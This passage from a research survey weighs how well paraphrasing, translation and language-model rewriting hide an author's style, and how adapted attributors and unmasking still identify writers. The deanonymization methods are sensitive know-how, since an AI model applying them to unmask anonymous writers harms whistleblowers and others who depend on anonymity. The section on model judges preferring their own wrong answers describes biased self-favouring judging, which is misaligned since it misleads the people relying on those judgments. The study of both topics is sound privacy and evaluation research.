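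ParChoice, a later program by Gröndahl and Asokan, makes larger changes. It combines several kinds of paraphrase, including synonyms, alternative phrases and grammatical changes such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Combinations multiply quickly, since ten independent choices between two wordings already give 1,024 versions of a sentence. ParChoice picks among them with a classifier of its own, so it doesn't need access to the adversary's attributor. Sentences keep their order and most of their content, but their grammar can change, which Mutant-X can't do. (An adversary could also train on the output of such tools, a threat that Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, accuse existing obfuscators of ignoring.)

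### Round-trip translation

Translating a text into another language and back can change every sentence, including its grammar, but usually keeps the sentences in order. Wang and colleagues did this with Google's translator on the essays from their control group, so the original and translated versions had the same subject and writers. They reused the attributor from their main experiment, which had not been trained on translated text.

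With ten candidates, translation through Japanese lowered the attributor's accuracy from 36.6% to 23.6%, a retention of 51%, which is close to the result for people imitating McCarthy. Retention was 62% for translation through German and 71% for German and then Japanese, so the extra language didn't help.

Some sentences came through translation and back unchanged. "It is a really perfect place to live" returned from Japanese word for word, although this happened less often with Japanese than with German. The misspelling "optomistic" also survived translation through German, and a habitual misspelling can identify someone. Wang and colleagues also object that an online translator receives the original text, and that a powerful adversary may be able to see who is using it. A whistleblower would therefore need a translator that runs offline.

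### Rewriting with language models

A language model can change vocabulary, grammar and sentence boundaries at once. StyleRemix, a system from 2024, controls these changes by attaching small modules to a language model. Each module shifts the text along one of seven scales: formality, length, sentiment, complexity, concreteness, directness and narrative style. The system selects scales based on what is distinctive about the author, so a very formal writer would need different modules from a long-winded one.

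Most people would just ask a chatbot to hide their style. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on reviews and blog posts by 25 authors. They had trained verifiers for each author on original texts only. The strongest type of verifier averaged an F1 score of 0.94 before rewriting. (F1 combines the share of an author's texts that are correctly identified with the share of identifications that are correct.) The score fell to 0.63 after GPT-4's rewriting and 0.50 after Llama's. They didn't measure how well either model kept the meaning, so Llama's score may be lower because it changed the meaning more.

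These averages are a poor guide to the risk for any one person. After GPT-4's rewriting, the score for one film reviewer fell from 0.99 to 0.01, while another's stayed at 0.98. A third reviewer's score was 0.72 after GPT-4's rewriting and zero after Llama's. Shokri and colleagues divide authors into those whom paraphrasing protects and those whom it doesn't, but their statistical tests support this division for Llama and not for GPT-4.

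They also identified the feature that one kind of verifier relied on most for each author, and told the model to change it, for example by using more double quotation marks. With GPT-4, this lowered that verifier's average score from 0.68 to 0.55 on blog posts and from 0.58 to 0.51 on film reviews, but only from 0.42 to 0.40 on Yelp reviews. As with Mutant-X, the same verifier guided the rewriting and scored the results.

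In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin, Leekha and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite collections of tweets by celebrities. They tested the rewrites on BigBird, a neural network trained to verify authorship using other original tweets by the same people. Each test pair contained two texts by one person, one of them rewritten. They report that, of the pairs BigBird had classified correctly before the rewriting, it classified 92% as written by different people afterwards.

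Success varied with the genre and the prompt. A plain request to paraphrase fooled the verifier on 90% of tweet pairs but only 23% of fan fiction pairs. The best prompt for fan fiction, which told Mistral to think strategically and change at most 30% of the text, succeeded 83% of the time.

The 92% doesn't measure how much signal was left. The verifier outputs "same author" whenever its score is at least 0.29, a threshold that Alperin and colleagues chose before the rewriting. If rewriting lowers all the scores, including those for texts by different people, an adversary could recover some of the accuracy by lowering the threshold, and the AUC would show how much.

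Giving the model a description of the author's style may add little. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B read five samples of a person's writing and describe their tone, vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by that person to suppress those habits. The attributors were neural classifiers trained on the original texts, and the table gives their F1 scores as percentages.

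| Instruction to the rewriter | 10 bloggers | 9 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 66.5 | 76.8 |
| Paraphrase | 36.6 | 29.4 |
| Use a neutral style | 24.1 | 22.6 |
| Suppress the described habits | 26.0 | 20.8 |

Paraphrasing alone provided most of the protection, and asking for a neutral style provided nearly all of the rest. The choice of model mattered more than the description. When MiniCPM3-4B, another small model, used the descriptions, the scores were 49.5 and 47.9.

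Guidance made a bigger difference in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, where the attributor was an agent based on GPT-4.1 that had no training on rewritten articles. The agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article, and the correct answer was yes half the time. Its F1 score was 0.827 on the originals, 0.762 after a plain paraphrase, and 0.561 after a rewrite whose instructions came from the agent's own explanation of how it had recognised the author. Guessing gives about 0.5, so the plain paraphrase left roughly 80% of the above-chance score and the guided one left 19%.

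The same plain paraphrase looked far more effective on another task, in which the agent had to search for the author among many journalists. The agent's top three guesses included the right name for 15.6% of the originals and 3.5% of the paraphrases, a retention of about 22%. A defender who tested only this search task would badly underestimate an adversary who already suspected someone.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) suggests why even a plain paraphrase can mislead a fixed attributor. When language models rewrote personal narratives, function words and vocabulary changed the most, and the rewritten texts were more alike in style than the originals. Every author may then look unfamiliar to an attributor trained on originals, even if smaller differences between the authors remain. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that targeted rewriting also makes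 it harder to identify which language model wrote a summary, though accuracy is high on unmodified text.

### Several rewriters in a row

Combining rewriting methods did not hide the author in *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026), which tested three methods on Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. The methods were translation through Spanish and German, paraphrasing with an older model called PEGASUS, and rewriting by a small language model in the voice of an invented person. The attributor compared the 100 most frequent words with those in eight original texts by Hughes and two other writers. It attributed all seven combinations to Hughes, including the one that used all three methods.

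The test was easy for the attributor because the original manifesto was among the eight texts, but this may not have decided the result. In Dilworth's table of distances, the closest of the other seven texts is also by Hughes for every combination of steps. With the invented voice alone, though, that text is only slightly closer than the nearest one by another writer (1.310 compared with 1.316). Adding steps didn't always move the manifesto further from the original. The invented voice alone moved it 1.05, while all three steps together moved it only 0.93.

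Only the versions that contained invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones fooled the attributor, which failed on them completely. These characters stop a program from recognising the words but leave the text looking the same to a human reader. Cleaning them up would restore Hughes's words, and Dilworth acknowledges that a website could simply remove or convert them.

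### Protecting a whole account

People who post regularly need protection for all of their posts together. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) built a program for this called AAST, described in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*. AAST condenses each post into a more general version, and a language model uses that version to write several candidate posts. AAST discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest so that one set of the user's posts looks less like another set of their posts and more like posts by other people.

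This changes more than paraphrasing does, because the language model never works from the original wording. The test also differed from the usual one. The attributor, LUAR, had to match one set of rewritten posts to another set from the same account, among 250 Reddit users. Ma and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right account always comes first and about 2.4 for guessing.

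With one post in each set, the better version of AAST scored 2.2, so LUAR did no better than chance. With 16 posts, AAST's best score was 39.8. Two older obfuscators that treat each text separately did worse. JAMDEC, which uses small language models and filters their output, scored 54.7, and KiP, which uses a language model trained to hide style, scored 92.7. A test on single posts would have suggested that AAST removed the signal entirely. Some of the remaining signal may have been subject matter, which AAST tries to preserve.

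Choosing posts together was the main reason for AAST's advantage. Without that step, the risk rose with the number of posts, while text quality stayed about the same. AAST chooses posts with a LUAR-based model, which gives it an advantage when LUAR is also the attributor, so Ma and colleagues also tested other attributors. With 16 posts per set, a verifier from a PAN contest had an AUC of 0.64 on AAST's output, 0.81 on JAMDEC's and 0.93 on KiP's. With a verifier that used traditional stylometric features, the AUC was 0.72 for AAST, but the order of the other two was reversed, with 0.90 for JAMDEC and 0.84 for KiP.

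## Finding which features survive

A paraphraser changes some of a writer's identifying features much more than others. To test directly which ones survive, researchers can build an attributor that uses only one kind of feature and compare its accuracy before and after rewriting. More often, they delete a feature from the original texts and measure how far accuracy falls. This shows how informative the feature was, but not whether it survives paraphrasing.

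In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A network trained on responses without punctuation, formatting and other special characters was still right 95.1% of the time. Shuffling the words as well lowered accuracy to 88.9%, and shuffling the letters lowered it to 39.1%. Most of the signal was therefore in the choice of words, and little was in their order. But a paraphraser does roughly the opposite of shuffling, since it replaces the words and keeps the ideas in order.

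### Spelling, punctuation and function words

*The Assistant Erased You* compares simple corrections with full rewriting. Its rewriter, Qwen2.5-1.5B, followed one of three instructions: correct only the spelling and grammar (light rewriting), make the text clearer and more professional (heavy rewriting), or improve it while preserving the author's voice. The texts included the blogs, the Reuters articles and emails by 20 Enron users. The surface attributor and LUAR were fixed.

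Light rewriting lowered the surface attributor's score by 5 points on the blogs, a retention of 94%, and by 3.7 points on the emails, though the email drop could be chance. A conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate text, lowered LUAR's score by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for heavy rewriting of the blogs. Even with misspellings corrected, the rest of the text still contained plenty of evidence for the attributors to use.

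Function words survive heavy rewriting less well. An attributor that used only function words became much less accurate, even on the Reuters articles, where the other attributors lost little accuracy. This fits the findings of *Voice Under Revision*. When a language model rewrites a sentence, it generates every word again, including the small ones that a human editor would probably overlook, and its own tendencies influence those words whoever the author was.

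These changes can push different authors in the same direction. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers that predict personal traits from writing. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the authors were older and had stronger moral concerns. An adapted attributor could allow for a shift like this.

### Syntax and organisation

The evidence on syntax is less direct. When *The Assistant Erased You* shuffled the words in its texts, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, while that of MiniLM, an embedding of general meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36%. The paper presents this as evidence that LUAR responds to style. But LUAR was trained on ordinary sentences, so it may do badly on scrambled ones only because they are unlike its training data. The network that Sun and colleagues trained on shuffled text lost only about six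 points. Neither test shows whether an author's grammatical habits survive paraphrasing.

Organisation should survive more often, because paraphrasers usually keep the points in their original order, but it may not reveal much. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to decide whether a person or an AI came up with a document's ideas. They trained it only on outlines, in which each item had a role, such as "Event Account" or "Evaluation", and a short description of the content in new words. With the roles alone, the AUC was 0.601, not far above guessing. With the descriptions alone it was 0.993, and it was also 0.993 when the items were in random order. This test only compared humans with AI, so individual people may still have recognisable ways of organising a text.

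Visible layout is more distinctive, at least for chatbots. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text in chatbot responses with a placeholder, keeping only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Their network still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. A paraphraser that keeps the bullet points may also keep this signal.

### When the topic identifies the author

The results of heavy rewriting in *The Assistant Erased You* depended on what people were writing about:

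| Texts | Chance | Surface attributor | Retention | LUAR | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 51% | 81.5% → 15.0% | 16% |
| Enron emails | 5% | 93.8% → 65.0% | 68% | 71.3% → 18.8% | 21% |
| Reuters news | 4% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 89% | 71.0% → 70.0% | 99% |

LUAR lost most of the signal on the blogs and emails but only one point on the news articles. Each Reuters journalist covered a particular beat, and making an article more professional doesn't change what it is about. Attribution from function words declined, which suggests that the rewriting did weaken the journalists' styles, but LUAR could still distinguish the journalists by subject. Testing whether a rewriter hides style therefore requires authors who write about the same things.

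The losses on the blogs and emails may be overstated because both attributors were fixed. Pooling several posts gives some evidence of this. With 20 blog authors, LUAR identified everyone once it had eight original posts from each, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off near 50%. Guessing would get 5% right, so about 47% of the above-chance accuracy remained, although the paper concludes that pooling doesn't recover the lost identity. As in the semicolon example, a fixed attributor can stop improving while some signal remains.

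The choice of assistant made little difference. On the blogs, LUAR's retention was 26% after heavy rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and 24% after heavy rewriting by Gemini Flash. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped the surface attributor, but LUAR still lost most of the signal. Some of the initial accuracy on the Enron emails came from sign-off names and quoted text. With these removed, the surface attributor started at 85% accuracy and LUAR at 58%, and heavy rewriting lowered those figures by 30 and 39 points.

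Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a wider range of texts. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then had to name the author of the original and of both rewrites from memory. The texts were either private or recent. Nobody had published any of the public ones before Opus 5.5's release, so it could not have memorised them. The accuracy after rewriting is the average for the two rewrites:

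| Type of text | Opus 5.5 before | Opus 5.5 after | Retention | Retention with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% | 37% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% | 69% |
| Published peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% | 65% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% | 85% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% | 79% |

The private reviews came from only six researchers, so that row may not be typical of peer reviews. Still, the differences between the types are large, and topic probably explains part of them. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers who worked on the subject, given only five keywords. One of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when Opus 5.5 read the full text and had to say who wrote it. Topic may not account for all of the 53%, because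 an abstract has a style too. But a paraphraser that preserves a paper's content will leave a lot of evidence about its authors.

The topic of a peer review reveals little about the reviewer, who is discussing somebody else's work. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer only 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28.4% from the full review. Some reviews also contain a more obvious clue, a citation of the reviewer's own work. Among the published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, but a faithful paraphraser would have to keep it.

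### Why familiar authors stay recognisable

Desai and colleagues also asked each model to rate how familiar it was with an author, from 0 to 3, given only the name. For 34 stories, Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar. It named the right author for 32 of these before rewriting and for 27.5 on average afterwards, a retention of 86%. Judging by the totals for all the stories, it named the right author for about eight stories by less familiar writers before rewriting and about five afterwards, though these numbers are too small for a firm comparison.

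Desai and colleagues' explanation is that clues in the content survive. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the story "Lost Child" to Joyce Carol Oates, its stated reasons included the fragmentary sentences, the menacing speech without quotation marks, and the way this syntax went with the subject matter. A paraphraser could complete the sentences and add the quotation marks without making the story any less menacing. A model trained on a lot of an author's work can probably use many such clues, and can still identify the author after losing several of them.

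On the conference reviews, Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more often wrong when it mentioned the structure of the review. This is consistent with content being the better evidence, although a model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached its answer.

Deleting old posts would not help these authors, because the models have already learned from those posts. The paraphrasing test may understate the risk, because it did not use the stronger Fable 5.2 to identify authors.

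### Who supplied the ideas and who supplied the prose

Stories that people write from an AI's outline give a cleaner test of whether ideas survive, because none of the original wording can carry over. For *IdeaLens*, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty wrote 50 stories after seeing only the outlines of originals written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Rajendhran and colleagues report that their detector classified the ideas in 96% of the originals and 68% of the human versions as AI-generated. Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI prose, flagged all of the originals but only 8% of the human versions.

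The 68% comes from 50 stories, so the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. The detector mostly missed stories whose writers had followed the outline but added events or details of an invented world. Ideas survived a complete change of wording but became harder to recognise when the writer mixed in new ones.

The reverse test used AI prose based on human plans. When the prompt gave only a topic, the detector classified 94.9% of the resulting documents as having AI ideas. When the prompt contained a full outline of a human-written text, the share fell to 6.8%, although Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the same documents as AI prose. The share fell most when the prompts added the outline's content to its structure. In benchmarks where a model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten human text, the detector classified the ideas as human 94.7% of the time.

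Ideas also survived a change of language. Rajendhran and colleagues had models write in 24 languages and converted the results into English outlines. The detector, trained only on English, flagged as AI 95.3% of the documents written from only a topic and 0.7% of those written from a full human outline. It tends to associate AI with details that could apply to almost anything and with claims that leave out drawbacks. A complaint about a hatch you can't open on a tripod, which is just as specific in Tamil as in English, makes a camera review look more human.

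General-purpose models can now make the same distinction without special training. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a sample of 860 documents with every combination of human and AI ideas and prose. Averaged over the four combinations, it was right about the ideas 96.6% of the time and about the prose 94.4%. On the human stories with AI ideas, it recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of cases, compared with 68% for IdeaLens. Where a model had written or edited the prose but the ideas were human, it was right about the ideas in 99.3% of cases and about the prose in only 81.2%. (Some of these documents had very light edits, so it is debatable whether their prose should count as AI-written.)

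These results show that rewriting can change nearly every word and still leave a strong signal about where the content came from. That doesn't mean ideas alone can identify an individual, because picking one person out of thousands is much harder than telling humans from AI.

### A language model's own fingerprint

Language models have recognisable styles too. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found these styles in vocabulary and syntax, and reported that models in the same family generally shared them and that further training could change them. Current models still have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of texts by models from eight other developers.

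Sun and colleagues tested whether such a fingerprint survives ordinary rewriting. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the five chatbots' responses, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph, then trained a new network on each kind of rewritten text. They repeated this with four base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. With four models, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

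| Rewriting | Five chatbots | Retention | Four base models | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | | 87.3% | |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92% | 71.7% | 75% |
| Translation | 91.8% | 92% | 74.0% | 79% |
| Summary | 58.1% | 49% | 44.7% | 32% |

All the chatbots had answered the same prompts, so the network couldn't rely on differences in what users had asked. Sun and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint is partly in the meaning, which is plausible. When they asked a language model to compare the chatbots, it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as shorter and more direct. A faithful paraphrase would keep those differences. But length and layout can also survive paraphrasing, so the 92% may not all come from meaning. Summaries remove much of the difference in length and detail, and they also removed about half of the signal.

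These retentions are far higher than LUAR's on the blogs, partly because these networks were adapted to the rewriting. They also had 10,000 training texts from each model, far more than most people have ever written.

A fingerprint can also pass from one model to another through training. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a network could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits reports that its developer had trained it on Claude's output. A surviving fingerprint may therefore point to the model that supplied the training data instead of the one that wrote the text. (Deliberate imitation of another model is a separate problem.)

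### Paraphrasing more than once

Repeated paraphrasing might remove the signal that one paraphrase leaves. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) paraphrased texts three times in a row. Fixed classifiers then attributed the texts to one of seven candidates: human writers as a group, or one of six language models. All seven had continued the same openings. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores; guessing would score about 0.14.

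| Classifier and paraphraser | Original | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Weighted word counts, ChatGPT | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| BERT, Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The first paraphrase caused most of the loss of signal. BERT, a neural network, was the best classifier on the original texts, but after ChatGPT paraphrased them it did worse than a classifier using simple word counts, probably because the word counts relied more on subject matter. Pegasus, which paraphrases one sentence at a time, removed less of the signal than ChatGPT.

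ChatGPT was both a paraphraser and one of the seven candidate authors, and BERT attributed most of its paraphrases to ChatGPT. BERT's score fell by 57.1% after paraphrasing when Tripto and colleagues counted the original author as correct, but by only 6.9% when they counted ChatGPT as correct. BERT had detected ChatGPT's style, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the original author's signal was gone.

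A later experiment suggests why additional rounds achieve so little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two similar versions. In one sentence about the filibuster, for instance, "safeguard" alternated with "protection". With GPT-4o-mini, each version differed from the one two rounds earlier by only about 17% on average, measured in character edits. The cycle persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or switched between four models.

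Once a text is in such a cycle, further paraphrasing mostly restores wording from two rounds ago, so it probably removes little more of the signal. Texts by different authors can also end up in different cycles, because each cycle depends on what the original sentence meant.

The signal keeps falling for longer if each round changes the style and level of detail. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, took research problems from 846 computer science papers and had language models propose their own solutions. They summarised both the human and the AI ideas, then rewrote them in four more stages, each time choosing between a plain paraphrase, a simple version for non-experts, a brief summary and a detailed technical version. They trained new classifiers at every stage. The best one, which was also given the research problem, had an F1 score of 92.3 after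 the first summary and 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2 after the following stages. Guessing gives about 50, so the classifier's margin over guessing at the last stage was about 31% of its margin at the first.

Simplification for non-experts did the most damage. It may remove the technical details that made an idea distinctive, and a later technical rewrite then has to fill them back in, so the decline could come partly from changes to the ideas themselves. It could also come from weak classifiers, which were trained on only a few thousand texts, compared with more than 800,000 for IdeaLens.

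### Models that favour their own answers

Language models often judge other models' answers against their own, and they tend to prefer their own. This gives another way to test whether a signal has survived, because the model reading the text also wrote it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five open models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against a competitor's. When their own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, the judges were more likely to prefer answers that they recognised as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

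Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the correct answer. The effect was modest. In a further test with four other models, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 points. Lower quality is unlikely to explain the effect, because human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals, and judges reacted less to the same changes when neither answer was their own.

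Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer. Both answers were then in the judge's style, but self-recognition and self-preference went up. When style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with. The two answers in each pair reflected different choices, so a judge could recognise its own as the one it would have given.

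Other explanations are possible, since paraphrasing may have made some of the competitors' answers less convincing. But another experiment also suggests that style and belief both matter. When Mahbub and Feng attached a judge's own style of reasoning to the competitor's correct choice, the three stronger models became more willing to accept that choice. Rewriting can therefore weaken one cue while the reader still relies on another. A faithful paraphraser has to preserve the author's opinion, so it can't easily remove that cue, and it would have the same difficulty with a signal deliberately placed in the meaning.

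### Survival by feature

The ratings below apply when a language model rewrites a text while trying to preserve its meaning. They are approximate because the studies used different texts and readers.

| Feature | Typical survival | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | Low for errors, uncertain for punctuation | Correction removes most errors, but light rewriting left 94% retention on blogs because other features remained (*The Assistant Erased You*) |
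| Function words | Low with fixed attributors | Attribution from function words fell substantially, even on news articles (*The Assistant Erased You*) |
| Syntax | Uncertain | Tests that shuffle words measure what attributors use, and don't involve paraphrasing (Sun and colleagues) |
| Organisation | Probably high, but weak as evidence | The roles of passages alone barely separated human from AI documents, with an AUC of 0.601 (Rajendhran and colleagues) |
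| Topic | High | Retention was 99% for LUAR on news articles, and 79% to 90% on research papers (Desai and colleagues) |
| Ideas | High | IdeaLens recognised AI ideas in 68% of stories that people had written from outlines, and Fable 5.2 in 98% (Desai and colleagues) |
| A chatbot's overall fingerprint | High after paraphrase or translation, about half after a summary | Adapted networks had retentions of 92%, 92% and 49% (Sun and colleagues) |

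## Testing against a reader who expects the rewriting

A rewritten text can fool a fixed attributor and still identify its author. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) describes the simplification program from the 2017 PAN contest, which counts the contractions in a document, such as "don't", and the full forms, such as "do not". If contractions are more common, the program expands them all. Otherwise, it contracts all the full forms. Someone who nearly always writes "don't" therefore ends up with only "do not", and vice versa. An attributor that relied on contractions in their original texts would mistake each writer for the other, but anyone who knew the rule could infer which form each writer originally preferred.

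A program that expanded every contraction would remove this clue for all readers, since both writers' texts would contain only "do not". But it would look worse than the reversible program when tested with a fixed attributor. The attributor would assign every text to the second writer and be right half the time, whereas the reversible program would make it wrong nearly every time. The test can distinguish the two programs only if the attributor is given examples of their output.

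### Training an attributor on rewritten texts

An adversary who has a copy of the obfuscator can prepare for it by adversarial training:

1. Collect known texts by each candidate.
2. Run all of them through the obfuscator.
3. Label each rewritten text with the name of the person who wrote the original.
4. Train an attributor on the rewritten texts.
5. Use this attributor on the anonymous text.

The adversary never needs the original version of the anonymous text, because the attributor learns what each candidate's writing looks like after rewriting.

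Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested an attributor that expects rewriting in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*. They used 100 blog posts by each of 15 people, 80 for training and 20 for testing. With 15 possible authors, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. Their attributor was a random forest with Writeprints features. They rewrote posts with the simplification program and with Mutant-X, which replaces words until a classifier names the wrong author. The table gives the attributor's accuracy and, in brackets, its above-chance accuracy as a share of that on the original posts. For rewritten posts, this share is the retention.

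| Attributor trained on | Original posts | Simplified posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% (63%) | 44.3% (54%) |
| Simplified posts | 57.3% (72%) | 68.6% (88%) | 57.3% (72%) |
| Mutant-X posts | 72.0% (93%) | 48.5% (60%) | 75.7% (99%) |
| Both kinds of rewritten post | 68.3% (88%) | 63.9% (82%) | 69.0% (89%) |
| Both kinds and originals | 66.3% (85%) | 61.2% (78%) | 68.8% (89%) |

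On the Mutant-X posts, a fixed attributor was right 44.3% of the time and an adapted one 75.7%, only a point less than on the originals. Retention rose from 54% to 99% although the posts were the same. By Fano's inequality, the fixed attributor's result guarantees about 0.8 bits of information about the author per post, and the adapted attributor's guarantees about 2.2 bits, practically as much as the result on the originals. (With 300 test posts, each accuracy is uncertain by five or six points, so the true retention could be nearer 90%.)

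The choice of attributor also changes which obfuscator looks better. Mutant-X did more damage to the fixed attributor, while the simplification program did more damage to the adapted ones. Zhai and colleagues think the simplification program did better there because it made larger changes. Its output was also less similar to the originals, with an average METEOR score of 0.38 versus 0.46 for Mutant-X.

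One possible reason Mutant-X protected the bloggers so little is that many of its changes may have exploited peculiarities of the classifier that guided it without hiding much about the author. That classifier and the fixed attributor were both random forests with Writeprints features, trained on the same posts. An attributor trained only on simplified posts supports this explanation, since it was 13 points more accurate on the Mutant-X posts than the fixed attributor. Training on Mutant-X output added another 18 points, so knowing which tool had been used still mattered more.

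Mutant-X also needs the author's identity, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to it. For example, if the search often pushes one blogger's posts towards the same wrong candidate, an adapted attributor can learn that pattern as a new clue.

Adapting the attributor helped more with some bloggers than others. Accuracy on one blogger's simplified posts rose from 45% with the fixed attributor to 80% with the one trained on simplified posts. Another blogger was always identified correctly, while the highest accuracy for a third blogger was 35%.

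### When the adversary guesses wrong

An adversary may train an attributor on the output of the wrong obfuscator. The attributor trained on Mutant-X posts correctly attributed 48.5% of the simplified posts, slightly less than the 50.7% for the fixed attributor, which had no adversarial training. The paper's abstract says that wrong assumptions leave accuracy at or above the fixed attributor's level. That is true of the average over the two wrong guesses (52.9% compared with 47.5%) but not of this case, though a gap of two points could easily be chance.

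If the adversary knows that the author used one of several tools, training on a mixture of their outputs is safer. Zhai and colleagues kept the mixed training set at 1,200 posts, with 600 from each obfuscator, so the attributor was trained on only half as many examples from the tool the author used. Its retention was still 82% on simplified posts and 89% on Mutant-X posts.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic case. That attributor learned from originals and both kinds of rewritten post, so the adversary doesn't need to know whether the author used an obfuscator. Retention was at least 78% on the rewritten posts, but accuracy fell by about ten points on the originals.

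In these mixtures, however, the pool of tools always included the right one. The two wrong guesses suggest a retention of 60% to 72% against a tool outside the pool, but two old programs that both replace words are limited evidence of what would happen with a new one.

### Recognising rewritten text

Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan studied whether an adversary could tell that a text had been rewritten. The older obfuscators often choose words that don't fit their context. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, Mutant-X turned "I'm not an expert" into "I am non an expert". Mahmood and colleagues used early language models (versions of BERT and GPT-2) to estimate how likely each word was in its context, and a classifier used these estimates to decide whether the text had been rewritten.

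The researchers tried 160 combinations of language model, type of estimate and classifier on scholarly texts and blogs. In half of the tests, they used only rewritten texts that had fooled an attributor. The best combination in each test had an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.95, with an average of 0.87. Because most of the texts were originals, calling everything rewritten would score only about 0.2. But the 0.87 overstates how well an adversary would do, because the researchers picked the best combinations after seeing the results. An adversary would have to choose in advance, and half of the combinations scored 0.72 or less.

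The average error rate also varied greatly between obfuscators, from 7% for the simplification program to 48% for the program that pushes texts towards the average and 72% for Mutant-X. Mutant-X was therefore the hardest to detect, but in Zhai and colleagues' tests, which used a different version of it, it was also the tool that an adapted attributor could best overcome. An adversary who can't detect the rewriting could still use the attributor trained on all three kinds of post.

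Current language models usually write more predictable text than people do, so unlikely words are a poor clue that a model has rewritten something. Detectors such as Pangram 4, which use other clues, can usually recognise a model's text even when a person supplied the outline. Light edits are harder to detect, but they leave more of the author's style.

### Unmasking

Some attribution methods resist obfuscation without training on examples of it. Koppel and Schler's unmasking method trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the features the classifier relied on most, and repeats the process with the remaining features. If one person wrote both sets, accuracy falls quickly as features are removed, because only a few superficial ones separate the sets. Accuracy falls more slowly when the sets have different authors, because their styles differ throughout.

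Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) tested unmasking in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*. They assumed that Madison had written the twelve disputed *Federalist* papers and wanted to hide it. A program selected 14 frequent words and punctuation marks that distinguished Madison from Hamilton and calculated how often each would have to occur to no longer suggest Madison's authorship. In No. 49, for example, Madison would have to add "upon" six times and remove nine of the 16 uses of "on".

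These edits came to about 14 changes per thousand words, which a determined writer could manage. After the edits, five fixed attributors based on word lists from earlier studies all attributed every disputed paper to Hamilton. An attributor that relies on a few features is easier to fool. On average, the one that used three words lost 99% of its confidence in Madison, while the one that used 70 words lost 75%.

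Unmasking still linked the altered papers to Madison. When Kacmarcik and Gamon compared them with Madison's other papers, the classifier's accuracy fell quickly, as it does when two sets of texts have the same author. This makes sense because the edits affected only a few words, which are likely to be among the first that unmasking discards. Altering 35 different words, which took 25 changes per thousand words of text, weakened the link.

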